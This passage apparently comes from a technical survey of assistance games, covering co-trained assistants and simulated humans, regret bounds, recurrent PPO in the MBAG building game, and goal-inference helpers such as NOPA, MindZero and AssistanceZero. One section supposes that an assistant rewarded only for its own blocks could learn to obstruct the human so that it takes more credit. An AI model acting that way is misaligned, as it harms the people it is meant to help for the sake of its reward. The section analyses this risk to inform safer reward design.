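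*Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) trains agents to perform about equally well with familiar and new partners. The agents communicated successfully only when sending signals carried a penalty and some meanings were more common than others. If either condition was missing, their performance was consistent but poor.

Woodward and colleagues allowed only physical actions, which limited private codes but didn't eliminate them. Training still produced two rules that a person would have no reason to follow. In the game with a restricted view, each pair tended to start by moving in one particular direction, which differed between training runs. In the corridor, the simulated human ignored the assistant's question if it came late in the episode.

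Physical tasks can leave less room for arbitrary signals. *Assistive Gym* (2019), a simulator of care robots, uses PPO to train a robot and a simulated patient together on a shared reward. When the robot has to scratch under the upper arm, the patient learns to turn the arm toward it, which would help almost any robot, not only the one the patient trained with.

Recordings of people can also keep the simulated human closer to real behavior. *Co-GAIL* (2021) trains both players at once but guides them with demonstrations by pairs of people. It therefore loses the main convenience of joint training, which is that no human data is needed. People then tested the resulting robot policy in simulation.

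Woodward and colleagues suggest training the assistant with a population of partners instead. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (2022) takes a similar approach with robots that scratch an itch. It jointly trains human–robot pairs for different itch positions, which produces varied simulated humans, and then trains one new robot, the one meant for people, to work with all of them.

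### Assistance regret

None of these experiments guarantees that two learners will find a good pair of policies. The 63% guarantee of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues applies to a simpler game with many short rounds. In each round, the human sees a goal and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They measure performance by assistance regret:

$$\text{Regret}_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_R; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

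The first sum is the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have received, if chosen with knowledge of every goal in the sequence. The second is the total the players actually received. The factor α, here 1 − 1/e, is the share of the best total that the players have to match. If the best pair would average 0.9 per round, the players' guaranteed average approaches 0.57.

A device with a few buttons shows why a higher share is hard to guarantee. Its user may want any of 100 things, and each possible response satisfies some of those wants. With k buttons, the device can give at most k different responses, so designing the best code means choosing the k responses that together satisfy the most wants. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best result is NP-hard. Repeatedly choosing the response that satisfies the most remaining wants reaches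 that share. Each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best coverage, so after k choices at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a different algorithm for the repeated game but get the same share.

The 63% is a worst-case floor, and a particular pair may do much better. The time needed to reach it is a bigger practical problem. The bound on regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^{3/4}, so halving the bound on the average shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds. The bound also grows with the number of actions. With ten actions per player, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it guarantees nothing until about 100 million rounds.

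The human also has to follow an algorithm that plans a policy for both players from the goals so far, plays the human's part, and changes the plan rarely enough for the assistant to adapt by trial and error. A simulated human could follow this algorithm, but a person would not. The assistant must see the reward after every round, which real users seldom provide.

In a faster version, whose regret grows roughly as √T, the players agree on a codebook beforehand. The human signals each change of plan with a special sequence of actions, and the assistant looks up its new policy in the codebook. This version therefore relies on a private code that a new user would not know.

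Both guarantees assume that the sequence of goals is fixed in advance. If each goal can depend on what the players have done, no algorithm can keep the average shortfall from the best pair close to zero in every game. With three goals and two human actions, the shortfall can be at least one sixth of a point per round.

### One round of best response

Lazarski and Fisac replace the long search for a joint code with four steps of reasoning:

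1. H0 is a person who works as if alone.
2. R1 is a robot that expects H0.
3. H2 is a person who anticipates how R1 will react.
4. R3 is a robot that expects H2, and it is the one that people would use.

In the example of shapes A and L, two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot each add one. A needs both new blocks on the side, while L needs one on the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

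Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in A. A side block raises R1's belief only to one third, so R1 will probably still build L. H2 assumes that R1 sometimes makes mistakes. At the error level Lazarski and Fisac use for their plots, a person who wants A can expect 0.68 points from a side block and −0.24 from a top block. A person who wants L can expect 1.32 from a side block and 1.76 from a top block. H2 therefore places a side block for A and a top block for L, so R3 can treat a side block as proof of A.

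The same reasoning works from any starting belief strictly between 0 and 1, so the person can always get either shape. But the signal depends on R1's mistakes. If R1 never made any, H2 would expect 0 points from either move when the goal is A and 2 from either when it is L, and would have no reason to prefer one move over the other. In the calculations, a perfectly rational person acts on even a tiny difference in expected points. Real people may not notice such a small difference, and the study had no human participants.

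Lazarski and Fisac prove that this one round gives an optimal pair when every goal has its own signal and the human loses no reward by signaling. Their algorithm checks both conditions and runs in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The first condition can't hold if there are more goals than human actions, and MBAG has vastly more.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give a reason to be cautious about R3. They prove that in any game with a shared reward,

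$$J(H_2, R_3) \ge J(H_2, R_1) \ge J(H_0, R_1) \ge J(H_0, R_3).$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot is a best response to the person it expects. The middle step holds because H2 does at least as well with R1 as H0 does. In the block example, if 20% of people want A and the robots make no mistakes, the four averages are 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2 points. So R3 is the best robot for people who signal but the worst for people who don't.

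Milli and Dragan also used recorded demonstrations from 60 people who walked across a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some were only collecting points, while others knew that a learner would watch them. A robot that modeled people as only collecting points inferred the tiles' values at least as accurately as one that modeled them as teaching, even from the people who were trying to teach. One reason is that people vary. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach.

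Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot like R3 gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. That is true in the block example, but it also means that a person who wants L and casually places a side block gets the wrong shape.

### When to try joint training

Joint training is most promising when the useful signals are also useful actions, such as turning an arm toward a robot or walking toward the right fruit. It may also suit people who will use the same assistant for a long time and can learn how it behaves. It is a poor choice when many signaling codes would work equally well and each user is new. Simulated humans trained only on reward can also behave very unlike people, as Laidlaw and colleagues found in MBAG.

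Some systems with similar names avoid the problem by training only one side. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the assistant with a fixed language model playing the user, so the two can't invent a code together.

Before recruiting people, a designer can pair each assistant with simulated humans from other training runs. A large drop in score suggests that the assistant relies on a private code with its training partner. Tests with people should then record how often the assistant infers the right goal, separately from the team's score, because a few complete misunderstandings may barely change the average score. The tests should include people who have not practised with the assistant or been told to teach it. Comparing their first games with later ones would show how much of the benefit depends on the person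 learning the assistant's code.

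## Learning to help end to end with a recurrent policy

Once a designer has a human model, the simplest way to train an assistant is to put that model inside the environment and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The result is an end-to-end policy, a single network that maps the history of the interaction directly to an action. The designer doesn't explicitly train the network to estimate the goal, but if knowing the goal helps, the network should learn to infer it and keep the evidence in its recurrent memory.

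Laidlaw and colleagues trained a recurrent assistant policy end to end in MBAG, using PPO and a behavior-cloned human model. Training ran for 300 rounds, each using 64 steps from each of 256 parallel games, for a total of about 4.9 million steps. The assistant's network had six layers that combined information from neighboring cells and two recurrent layers that kept a separate memory for every cell.

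### Why PPO was a reasonable first choice

In principle, a recurrent network needs only simple arithmetic to keep a goal belief. In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a running sum:

$$\log b_t(\theta) = \log b_{t-1}(\theta) + \log \pi_H(a_t^H \mid s_t, \theta) + c_t,$$

where c_t is the same for every goal. In the earlier example of the stone and wooden houses, each stone block adds log 4 to the log odds of stone. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a linear memory can reproduce the belief exactly when the hidden state changes deterministically. A goal that stays the same all episode is the simplest such case. MBAG has far too many goals for one running total each, so the network would have to learn a summary, such as the likely block in each cell.

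Experiments also supported this approach. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) compares a carefully built recurrent agent with methods designed for particular kinds of hidden information. The recurrent agent learned faster and reached higher final scores in 18 of 21 environments. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports strong results for PPO in four cooperative testbeds, including Hanabi, with very little tuning.

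### The results in MBAG

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with the same human model over 1,000 episodes in the test houses. Each PPO row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Human model's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| Recurrent PPO | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
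| No memory | 72.4 | 200 | 2.2 |
| Reward from assistant's own actions only | 74.0 | 200 | 3.5 |
| Block-placing loss | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |

The recurrent assistant did not help. Even the best PPO assistant saved the human model only nine actions, and it built about a quarter as much as the AssistanceZero assistant in the same test.

The block-placing loss is an extra training signal that applies whenever the assistant places a block in a cell that the blueprint fills. It pushes the network toward the right block type for that cell, even if the assistant chose the wrong one. Calculating this loss requires the blueprint, which the assistant never sees. Training gradually phases out the loss over the first 2 million steps.

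In a larger comparison of 21 versions of PPO, the best one again scored 7.2, and the others scored between −14.4 and 2.8. A negative score means the assistant did more damage than useful building. All three changes seem to have been necessary. The best assistant's score fell to 0.0 with the memory restored, to 0.3 with the shared reward restored, and to 0.0 without the block-placing loss. However, the table above lists a score of 3.5 without that loss, for what appear to be the same settings. If the two figures come from separate training runs, luck could explain several of the smaller differences.

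Laidlaw and colleagues also tried adding an output that predicts the blueprint, with its own loss. This reduced the best assistant's score from 7.2 to 2.8. One possible reason is that PPO doesn't use the prediction to choose actions. The network may learn to represent the house better, but it still has to learn from reward what to do with that information.

### Why the assistant learns to do nothing

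Suppose that the assistant guesses where to put a block. The guess is completely right with probability p, and the block belongs nowhere with probability r. Otherwise, the cell is right but the type is wrong. According to the paper's appendix, a block of the wrong type scores 0, so the expected reward is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p - r) \cdot 0 + r \cdot (-1) = p - r.$$

(Under the edit-distance formula, a block of the wrong type would instead cost a point. The expected reward would then be 2p − 1, which makes guessing even less attractive.)

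As an invented example, suppose that a quarter of the empty cells within reach should hold a block. An untrained assistant picks a reachable empty cell and one of nine block types at random. Then p is 1/36, or about 0.03, and r is 0.75, so each guess loses an average of 0.72 points, while doing nothing loses none. PPO therefore makes placing blocks less likely.

A moderate improvement in guessing isn't enough for the assistant to escape this trap. If it learns to extend unfinished walls and reaches a p of 0.35 and an r of 0.40, it is right more than ten times as often as before, yet each guess still loses 0.05 points on average. The assistant may almost stop placing blocks before it learns to recognize cells where p exceeds r, and then it no longer gets the practice it needs. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly explain that the clearest signal early in training is that placing and breaking blocks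 tends to be wrong, so the assistant settles on building little or nothing.

With the shared reward, the PPO assistants either moved around without building or repeatedly placed and broke the same block. Repeating this cycle loses almost no reward, because breaking a misplaced block regains the point lost by placing it.

The human's share of the reward makes small differences hard to detect. In these tests, the human model placed or broke about 200 blocks per episode, or roughly one every seven or eight steps. For a rough calculation, suppose that it earns a point with probability 0.13 at each step, independently of the assistant. PPO judges an action by the discounted total of the rewards that follow, and the discount factor here was 0.95. The standard deviation of the human's contribution to that total is then

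$$\sqrt{\frac{0.13 \times 0.87}{1 - 0.95^2}} \approx 1.1 \text{ points}.$$

This random error is more than 20 times the average loss of 0.05 from one of the better guesses. PPO would have to average over more than 400 similar guesses just to reduce the error to 0.05. The guesses add more noise, because a sensible one can still be wrong for the particular house.

Laidlaw and colleagues also blame the length of the task. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps, and the total reward credited to each action includes the results of many later actions, which adds noise. Most of this noise comes from the next few dozen steps, because the discount factor reduces a reward 100 steps away to 0.6% of its value. But discounting also means that the assistant gets almost no credit for actions whose benefits come much later.

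This account is consistent with PPO easily learning to build when it could see the blueprint. The policy could then read the right block from the blueprint and reliably earn a point by placing it.

### The danger of rewarding only the assistant's own actions

Counting only the assistant's own blocks removes the noise from the human's rewards, but it also changes what the assistant is trying to achieve. In MBAG, the shared reward is the sum of a part earned by the human's action, r^H, and a part earned by the assistant's, r^R. Without discounting, the assistant's total is therefore

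$$\sum_t r_t^R = \big[d(s_1, \theta) - d(s_{T+1}, \theta)\big] - \sum_t r_t^H.$$

The term in brackets is the pair's progress on the house. For a given amount of progress, the assistant scores higher when the human contributes less.

Sometimes the human wants that, since a good assistant takes over work, but the formula gives the same credit for obstructing the human as for relieving them. If the two would normally split a 20-block wall evenly, the assistant would earn 10 points. If it instead blocks the human's path and builds the whole wall alone, it earns 20. The shared reward would total 20 in both cases, or less after discounting if the obstruction caused a delay, so it gives the assistant no reason to obstruct the human.

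Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training on this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may learn to stop the human from acting. Their experiments hardly tested this danger, since an assistant that builds only 7% of a house has little to gain from stopping the human.

A temporary version of the same change might be safer. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained a team of five agents for a competitive video game. Agent i received

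$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho},$$

where ρ_i is its individual reward, ρ̄ is the team average, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 called team spirit. A lower τ made the training signal less noisy early on. A designer could begin training an assistant mostly on its own actions, then move gradually to the shared reward, so that the final policy is trained for the right objective. The MBAG experiments compared only the two extremes.

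### Where recurrent policies have worked

Other experiments show that recurrent policies can learn to infer what their partners are doing. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) has the closest match to a fixed human model. In its game, four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions, and the shared reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Two of the agents repeat fixed cycles of actions from a random starting point, so the other two must infer the cycles by watching. Recurrent PPO learned to do this, memoryless PPO did worse, and agents that saw nothing failed. Unlike a misplaced block in MBAG, a wrong prediction reduces the reward no more than making no prediction, so the agents had no reason to stop guessing.

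The same study shows why a high score alone is weak evidence of inference. When all four agents learned together, agents that saw nothing scored about 9, close to recurrent PPO's 10, because they had all settled into predictable habits. When fixed partners replaced two of the agents after training, every version scored below 5.

Recurrent agents have also learned to help with a hidden goal. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) includes kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe. In the Demo Cook kitchens, the other cook has to infer the recipe from its partner's behavior, such as which ingredients the partner puts in the pot. In the simpler of these kitchens, recurrent agents averaged 172 points with the partner they had trained with, but only 36 with partners from other training runs. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi,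 Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent PPO agents in the same kitchen, giving each cook a view centered on itself. These agents averaged 167.6 points with their training partners and 104.2 with partners they had not trained with.

Hiding the recipe therefore did not by itself prevent PPO from learning. But a recipe is only three ingredients from a short list, so a lucky guess is far more likely than in MBAG. The cook who knew the recipe was also learning, and could adapt its behavior to make the recipe easier to guess. Some of that success came from private codes. In their new kitchens, Gessler and colleagues saw agents signal by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, a signal that new partners didn't understand. A fixed human model rules out such codes, but it also doesn't adapt to help the assistant learn.

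PPO apparently struggled in MBAG because it couldn't learn to use its memory from the rewards it received, and probably not because it lacked memory. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave agents recurrent layers with fixed random weights. The agents could still recall information from hundreds of steps earlier, and in most tasks they performed about as well as agents with trained memories. In MBAG, even the memoryless assistant can see part of the history, because the game marks who last changed each cell. But memory is clearly still useful there, since AssistanceZero also fails without it.

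A recurrent layer can also make PPO harder to train. In Assistax, Hinckeldey and colleagues tried 168 combinations of settings for each method and task. Recurrent versions of PPO did no better than memoryless ones, and they did worse when each agent learned independently. That comparison involved no hidden goals, so memory was less useful than in MBAG.

The negative result in MBAG also covers only one family of algorithms and a fairly short training run. Ni and colleagues got their best results with algorithms that reuse old experience, which PPO does not. They also found that agents learned better when the policy and the value estimate had separate recurrent networks, but in MBAG the two shared one. In a much simpler kitchen, Benintendi and colleagues trained for 30 million steps, about six times as many as the PPO assistant in MBAG. AssistanceZero also trained for longer than PPO and ran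 100 simulations before each action, so it used far more computation per step. A longer run or a different algorithm might do better than 7.2%.

Varying the number of possible houses, or the penalty for a misplaced block, would help show which feature of MBAG causes PPO to fail. A designer can also avoid this failure by training the assistant to estimate p and r for each cell directly. The assistant could then place a block only where p is greater than r, without having to learn that rule from noisy rewards.

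## Inferring the goal explicitly and planning on the belief

One part of the assistant turns the person's actions into a belief about their goal, and another chooses help that is worthwhile across the likely goals. With this separation, the assistant doesn't have to learn both what the person wants and how to help from one noisy reward.

A common way to form the belief is inverse planning. For each possible goal, a planning program computes what someone with that goal would do, and the goals whose plans fit the person's actions become more probable. This is in effect Bayes' rule with a planner as the human model. The planner can find sensible behavior in an unfamiliar home, but running it for hundreds of goals at every step is slow. A neural network that predicts the goal directly is faster but less reliable in unfamiliar situations. NOPA, which Puig and colleagues designed for Online Watch-And-Help,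 uses a network to suggest goals and a planner to check them.

### How NOPA chooses what to do

1. A goal proposal network compares the apartment's current state with its state at the start. NOPA draws 20 complete goals from the network's predictions, such as two plates, two forks and two water glasses on the kitchen table.
2. For each proposed goal, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps. It runs a limited search, so the predicted person is only roughly rational.
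3. Whenever the person acts, NOPA discards the proposals whose plans don't include that action.
4. When no proposals remain, or after 15 steps, NOPA draws 20 new ones.
5. A helping planner scores possible subgoals. The helper takes the first step toward the best one, and the cycle repeats.

The network takes only two snapshots as input because it learns from recordings of someone working alone. A helper changes the order of events, so a network that used the full sequence might fail as soon as the helper acted.

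A subgoal e is a relationship between two things, such as a plate being on the kitchen table or in the person's hand. The candidates come from the proposed goals, from the steps along the predicted plans, and from the apartment's initial state. NOPA gives each one the value

$$V(e) = w_r\, p(e)\, \max\big(T_P(e) - T_H(e),\, 0\big) - w_c\, T_H(e) - w_m\big[D(s_0, \hat{s}(e)) - D(s_0, s_t)\big].$$

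Here p(e) is the share of the remaining proposals that include e, while T_P(e) and T_H(e) are the numbers of steps the person and the helper would need to achieve e. D measures how much two states differ, s₀ is the initial state, s_t is the current one, and ŝ(e) is the state after the helper achieves e. The three terms are the expected time saved, the helper's effort and the extra disturbance to the apartment. Their weights in the experiments were apparently 1, 1 and 5.

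Puig and colleagues give the example of a person who has picked up two forks. The helper infers that the person is setting two places but cannot tell whether they will use the kitchen table or the coffee table, so it hands over two plates instead of guessing.

The formula explains this choice. As an invented example, suppose that the helper has already picked up the plates, so neither option disturbs the apartment further. Half of the proposals name each table. Under every proposal, the person would be holding plates in 11 steps and would put them on a table in 15. The helper could hand its plates over in 2 steps or reach either table in 3. The values are then

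$$V(\text{hand over}) = 1 \times (11 - 2) - 2 = 7, \qquad V(\text{kitchen table}) = 0.5 \times (15 - 3) - 3 = 3.$$

The coffee table also scores 3, so the helper hands the plates over. If the person then walks to the kitchen table and every remaining proposal is for that table, putting the plates there scores 9, which is higher than the score for handing them over. The helper changes its choice once more than five sixths of the proposals are for the same table.

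This caution depends on the 15-step prediction. If a proposed goal includes something that the person's predicted plan does not reach, NOPA sets the person's time for it at 100 steps. The kitchen table would then score 0.5 × 97 − 3 = 45.5, and the helper would choose it despite the uncertainty. The formula also leaves out the time a person would spend moving misplaced plates.

Including the initial state among the subgoals gives the helper two more options. A relationship that still holds takes no steps and scores 0, so the helper can wait if every other subgoal scores below 0. It can also put back an object it picked up by mistake, which saves the person no time but reduces the disturbance.

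### NOPA's results

In one test episode, the person was setting the kitchen table for three. They first walked toward the dishwasher, which led NOPA to discard proposals involving apples and salmon elsewhere in the kitchen. At step 8 they took a fork, and the helper immediately went to get a plate. At step 10 they headed for the kitchen table, which settled the location, but the number of places became clear only later.

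Puig and colleagues compared NOPA with several other helpers:

- An oracle that knew the true goal had a speedup of 1.29, which would cut a 120-step task to about 52 steps.
- One helper acted on the network's single likeliest goal.
- Another picked a goal at random at the start and kept to it.
- An empowerment helper ignored what the person seemed to want. It repeatedly drew random goals and pursued whichever subgoal was most common among their plans, in the hope of being useful for many goals.

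NOPA had a higher speedup than every helper except the oracle. Its lead over the helper that acted on the most likely goal was larger when the network was trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000. This makes sense because considering several guesses helps most when each is unreliable. Removing the inverse planning significantly reduced the speedup. Preventing the helper from returning objects slowed the task only slightly but caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment.

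These simulations favor inverse planning, because the program that played the person was the same one NOPA used to predict the person's actions. A trial with ten people was a harder test. It had 40 runs, with each of ten episodes run under four conditions: the person working alone, with NOPA, with the likeliest-goal helper and with the random-goal helper. The helpers ranked in the same order as before. NOPA's speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated person (p = 0.40), although ten episodes are too few to rule out a moderate drop.

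### Learning to explain what the person did

NOPA's network learns from recordings labeled with the true goal. A simulator supplies these labels for free, but in a real home someone would have to ask. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained language models to infer goals without any labels. At each step, the model reads a description of the apartment and of the person's actions so far, then lists ten possible goals θ₁ to θ₁₀ with probabilities q₁ to q₁₀. Its reward for the list is

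$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{10} q_i \log\big[P(a_{1:t} \mid \theta_i, s_{1:t})\, P(\theta_i)\big] - \sum_{i=1}^{10} q_i \log q_i.$$

The first probability is how likely the person's actions would be if θᵢ were the goal, and the second is how plausible that goal is to begin with. In the household experiments, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, estimates both. The last term is the entropy of the list, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly.

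Together, these terms reward the model for matching Bayes' rule. Suppose a list has only two goals and the products in the square brackets are 0.08 and 0.02. Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 80% and 20%, which earn the highest possible reward, −2.30. Assigning 100% to the first goal earns −2.53. Without the entropy term, the 80–20 answer would earn −2.80 and the 100% answer would still earn −2.53, so training would push the model toward certainty.

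A model could explain almost any action by claiming that the person wants every object in the apartment, but the plausibility estimate keeps the score for such an implausible goal low. The prompt also includes an instruction to propose diverse goals, which is a sensible precaution because the formula as printed would give a higher score for listing the same goal twice.

Training used 20 household episodes totaling 968 time steps. For each prompt, the model wrote 32 lists, and reinforcement learning made the better-scoring ones more likely. After training, the model produces its list without the large judge. NOPA's helping planner then chooses the actions, so the following results differ only in where the goal guesses come from.

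| Source of the goal guesses | Speedup before training (%) | Speedup after MindZero training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7 | – |

The suffixes 3B, 4B, 8B and 235B give the models' sizes in billions of parameters. The trained 4B model did better than the 235B model that had judged its answers, presumably because judging an explanation is easier than coming up with one. The 4B model beat Gemini-3-Flash by only 1.4 points across 16 test episodes, which could be chance. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, which newer models have since replaced, ran without extended reasoning because the helper has to act in real time.

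The smallest model gained little. It couldn't produce lists in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it to imitate the untrained 8B model. They suspect it also learned that model's poor guesses.

Removing parts of the method from the 4B version shows which ones mattered:

- Without the plausibility estimate, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 17.0%.
- With one goal instead of ten, it fell to 10.3%.
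- Without the entropy term, it fell to 5.2%.

A list of ten goals without the entropy term did worse than a single guess. Considering several goals apparently helps only if the model assigns them sensible probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues did not test NOPA itself. The test episodes were different, so the 19.1% can't be compared with the speedup of NOPA's oracle, which was 1.29, or 129% in the same units. The evidence for generalization to new homes is limited, because the paper's appendix lists one of the two test apartments among the training apartments.

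In a second task, a person in a grid of colored objects wants to put two particular ones together. MindZero training raised the speedup of a 4B model from 1.4% to 23.0%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash produced no speedup. Their guesses about the goal changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up. The comparison favors MindZero, however, because only its prompt included the hint that the person always collects the nearer object first.

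Twelve people then worked on four household tasks, alone and with each of three helpers. The average speedup was 2.6% with untrained Qwen3-4B, 19.7% with the MindZero version and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. The untrained model slowed people down in two of the four tasks, while MindZero sped them up in all four, by 8% to 38%. Gemini-3-Flash gave a larger speedup than MindZero in three tasks. The difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but the published error margins match calculations from only four task averages, so the study could have missed a sizable difference.

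### Explicit beliefs compared with end-to-end policies

None of these studies trains an explicit-belief assistant and an end-to-end policy on the same task with the same data, so the two approaches can only be compared indirectly.

A goal estimator can learn from labeled goals, or from actions it has to explain, at every step, whether or not the assistant helps. MindZero needed 968 time steps of data, though it started from a pretrained language model and relied on a large judge. The recurrent PPO assistant in MBAG still didn't help after about 4.9 million training steps, though that environment has far more goals. However, NOPA's explicit design needs a planner that predicts people reasonably well every time it runs, whereas an end-to-end policy needs a human model only during training.

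Planning on an inferred goal takes more computation than an end-to-end policy, which runs one network per action. NOPA plans for up to 20 proposals and then for every candidate subgoal. MindZero infers goals without planning but still plans how to help. Zhang and colleagues measured the saving on multiple-choice questions about what people in a home want or believe. AutoToM, which uses a language model for inverse planning while it answers, got 54.7% right with Qwen3-4B and needed about 178 trillion arithmetic operations. Qwen3-4B trained with MindZero got 72.7% right with 13 trillion. AutoToM reached 80.2% with Gemini-3-Flash, so slow inference can still be more accurate when the underlying model is strong.

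If a NOPA helper brings the wrong object, a designer can inspect its belief about the goal to see whether it inferred the wrong goal or inferred the right one and planned badly. An end-to-end policy may hold the same information in its memory, but not in a form anyone can read.

An assistant can also use an explicit belief to decide when to speak. In the home version of GOMA, by Ying and colleagues, the assistant estimates how much a fact would change the person's plan, and mentions the fact only if the change outweighs a fixed penalty for talking. For example, when a person who needs plates opens the fridge, the assistant tells them that the plates are on the coffee table. In simulation, this assistant had a speedup of 55.8%. Twelve participants also felt that it understood their goal better than a language-model assistant did, although both inferred goals by the same method. The difference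 was that the language-model assistant talked only about its own part of the task.

A belief is well calibrated if goals given a probability of 70% turn out to be right about 70% of the time. A designer can test this directly only if the assistant reports probabilities, and the reported probabilities can still be inaccurate. If NOPA discards 19 of its 20 proposals, the remaining one has a probability of 100%, even if it was kept by luck. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) limits such overconfidence in a robot arm that people steer with a joystick. It caps each goal's probability at 95%, and the robot starts helping only when a goal's probability exceeds 80%. The evaluations of NOPA and MindZero report accuracy and speedup, neither of which measures calibration.

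Good calibration matters because a helper that commits to its top guess about the goal will often be wrong. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), a model built around beliefs, desires and intentions predicted the goals of agents it had not seen in training. Halfway along an agent's path, the model's top guess was right 36% of the time, compared with 29% for the best of three simpler models.

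Some ambiguity about the goal remains even with a perfect planner. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building example, a side block makes progress toward either shape. An ideal end-to-end policy would learn when it is worth asking a question or trying something to see how the person reacts. NOPA's formula has no term for the value of finding out more, so its helper learns only from what the person does.

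In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) tested household robots that predict the user's next actions and do them without inferring the goal. One of these, STREAK, scored an F1 of 0.677 on recordings of people but only 0.002 with a simulated user who reacted to the robot. With the simulated user, it created about 1.6 extra actions for every action the user would have taken alone. Its errors compounded, as those of behavior-cloned models do. The paper's own method, GAP, infers goals and plans from them. It saved the user 17.7% of their actions, compared with 44.4% for an oracle that knew the user's future actions.

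This supports reasoning about goals, but it is weaker evidence about end-to-end reinforcement learning. STREAK was built to imitate a user's routine, whereas an assistant that trains by acting alongside a responsive human model encounters the effects of its own mistakes. GAP also learned which of its actions the user rejected, so goal inference may not explain all of its advantage.

### When the goal is not on the list

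Bayes' rule can't recover a goal that started with a probability of zero. If the true goal isn't among the hypotheses, more evidence only makes the assistant surer of a wrong one. MindZero's prompt for household tasks lists five types of task and 11 kinds of object, so the assistant will always mistake packing for a trip for some other task. End-to-end policies have a similar weakness because they train on a limited range of goals, but they have no explicit list of goals that a designer could check for gaps.

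In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let the list of candidate goals change during a conversation. A shopper might start with "cake ingredients", then add that the cake is for 12 people and must not contain dairy. A language model proposes goals, removes outdated ones and compares the rest in pairs to decide which are more likely. In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the pairwise comparison was always right when the candidates included the correct answer. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as for simpler methods.

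Fu and colleagues also have a language model propose new goals as the task proceeds, based on what the person has already finished or rejected. It keeps proposing until an estimated 95% of further suggestions would be repeats. The person may still want something the model would never suggest, so if their joystick movements point away from every proposed goal, the robot stops helping and returns full control. Even when the robot is confident, it contributes only a tenth of the arm's motion, so the person can easily override it. In a study with 12 people, 11 preferred this system to the alternatives, which included steering without help. Tasks took about as long as they did without help, but people spent less of that time steering.

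A designer can also combine the two approaches. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) passes a Bayesian belief about the user's goal to a reinforcement learning policy that learns how strongly to assist, and trains the belief model and the policy together. The policy can then learn to act under uncertainty without having to learn goal inference from the reward alone.

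MBAG has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so a list of 10 or 20 complete guesses would almost never include the right one. In AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues instead use a separate belief about the block type in each cell of the grid, which takes just 11,000 probabilities.

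## How AssistanceZero searches without knowing the goal

AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero's tree search to act on its beliefs about each block. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next action, the search uses those predictions to compare the assistant's possible actions, and the network learns from the results.

### What AlphaZero's search needs

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero plans. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, which is the expected result of the game. Before each training move, AlphaZero uses these outputs to guide a search of 800 simulations. After each game, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the final result.

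AlphaZero's search relies on perfect knowledge of the rules, which let a program calculate the position after any move and score a finished game. The search also needs to simulate the opponent's moves. Because AlphaZero trains against a copy of itself, the same network can suggest them.

In MBAG, the assistant can calculate what the grid will look like after any pair of actions, but it doesn't know what the human will do next or which blueprint determines the reward. AssistanceZero learns to predict both.

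### One network with four heads

The network has the same shared layers as the recurrent PPO assistant, including a separate memory for every cell. Laidlaw and colleagues add four small output networks, called heads, that all use what the shared layers produce from the history h:

- The policy head gives a probability for each assistant action. The program sets impossible actions to zero and rescales the rest.
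- The value head averages the shared layers' output over the whole grid and reduces it to one number, the discounted reward to expect from now on.
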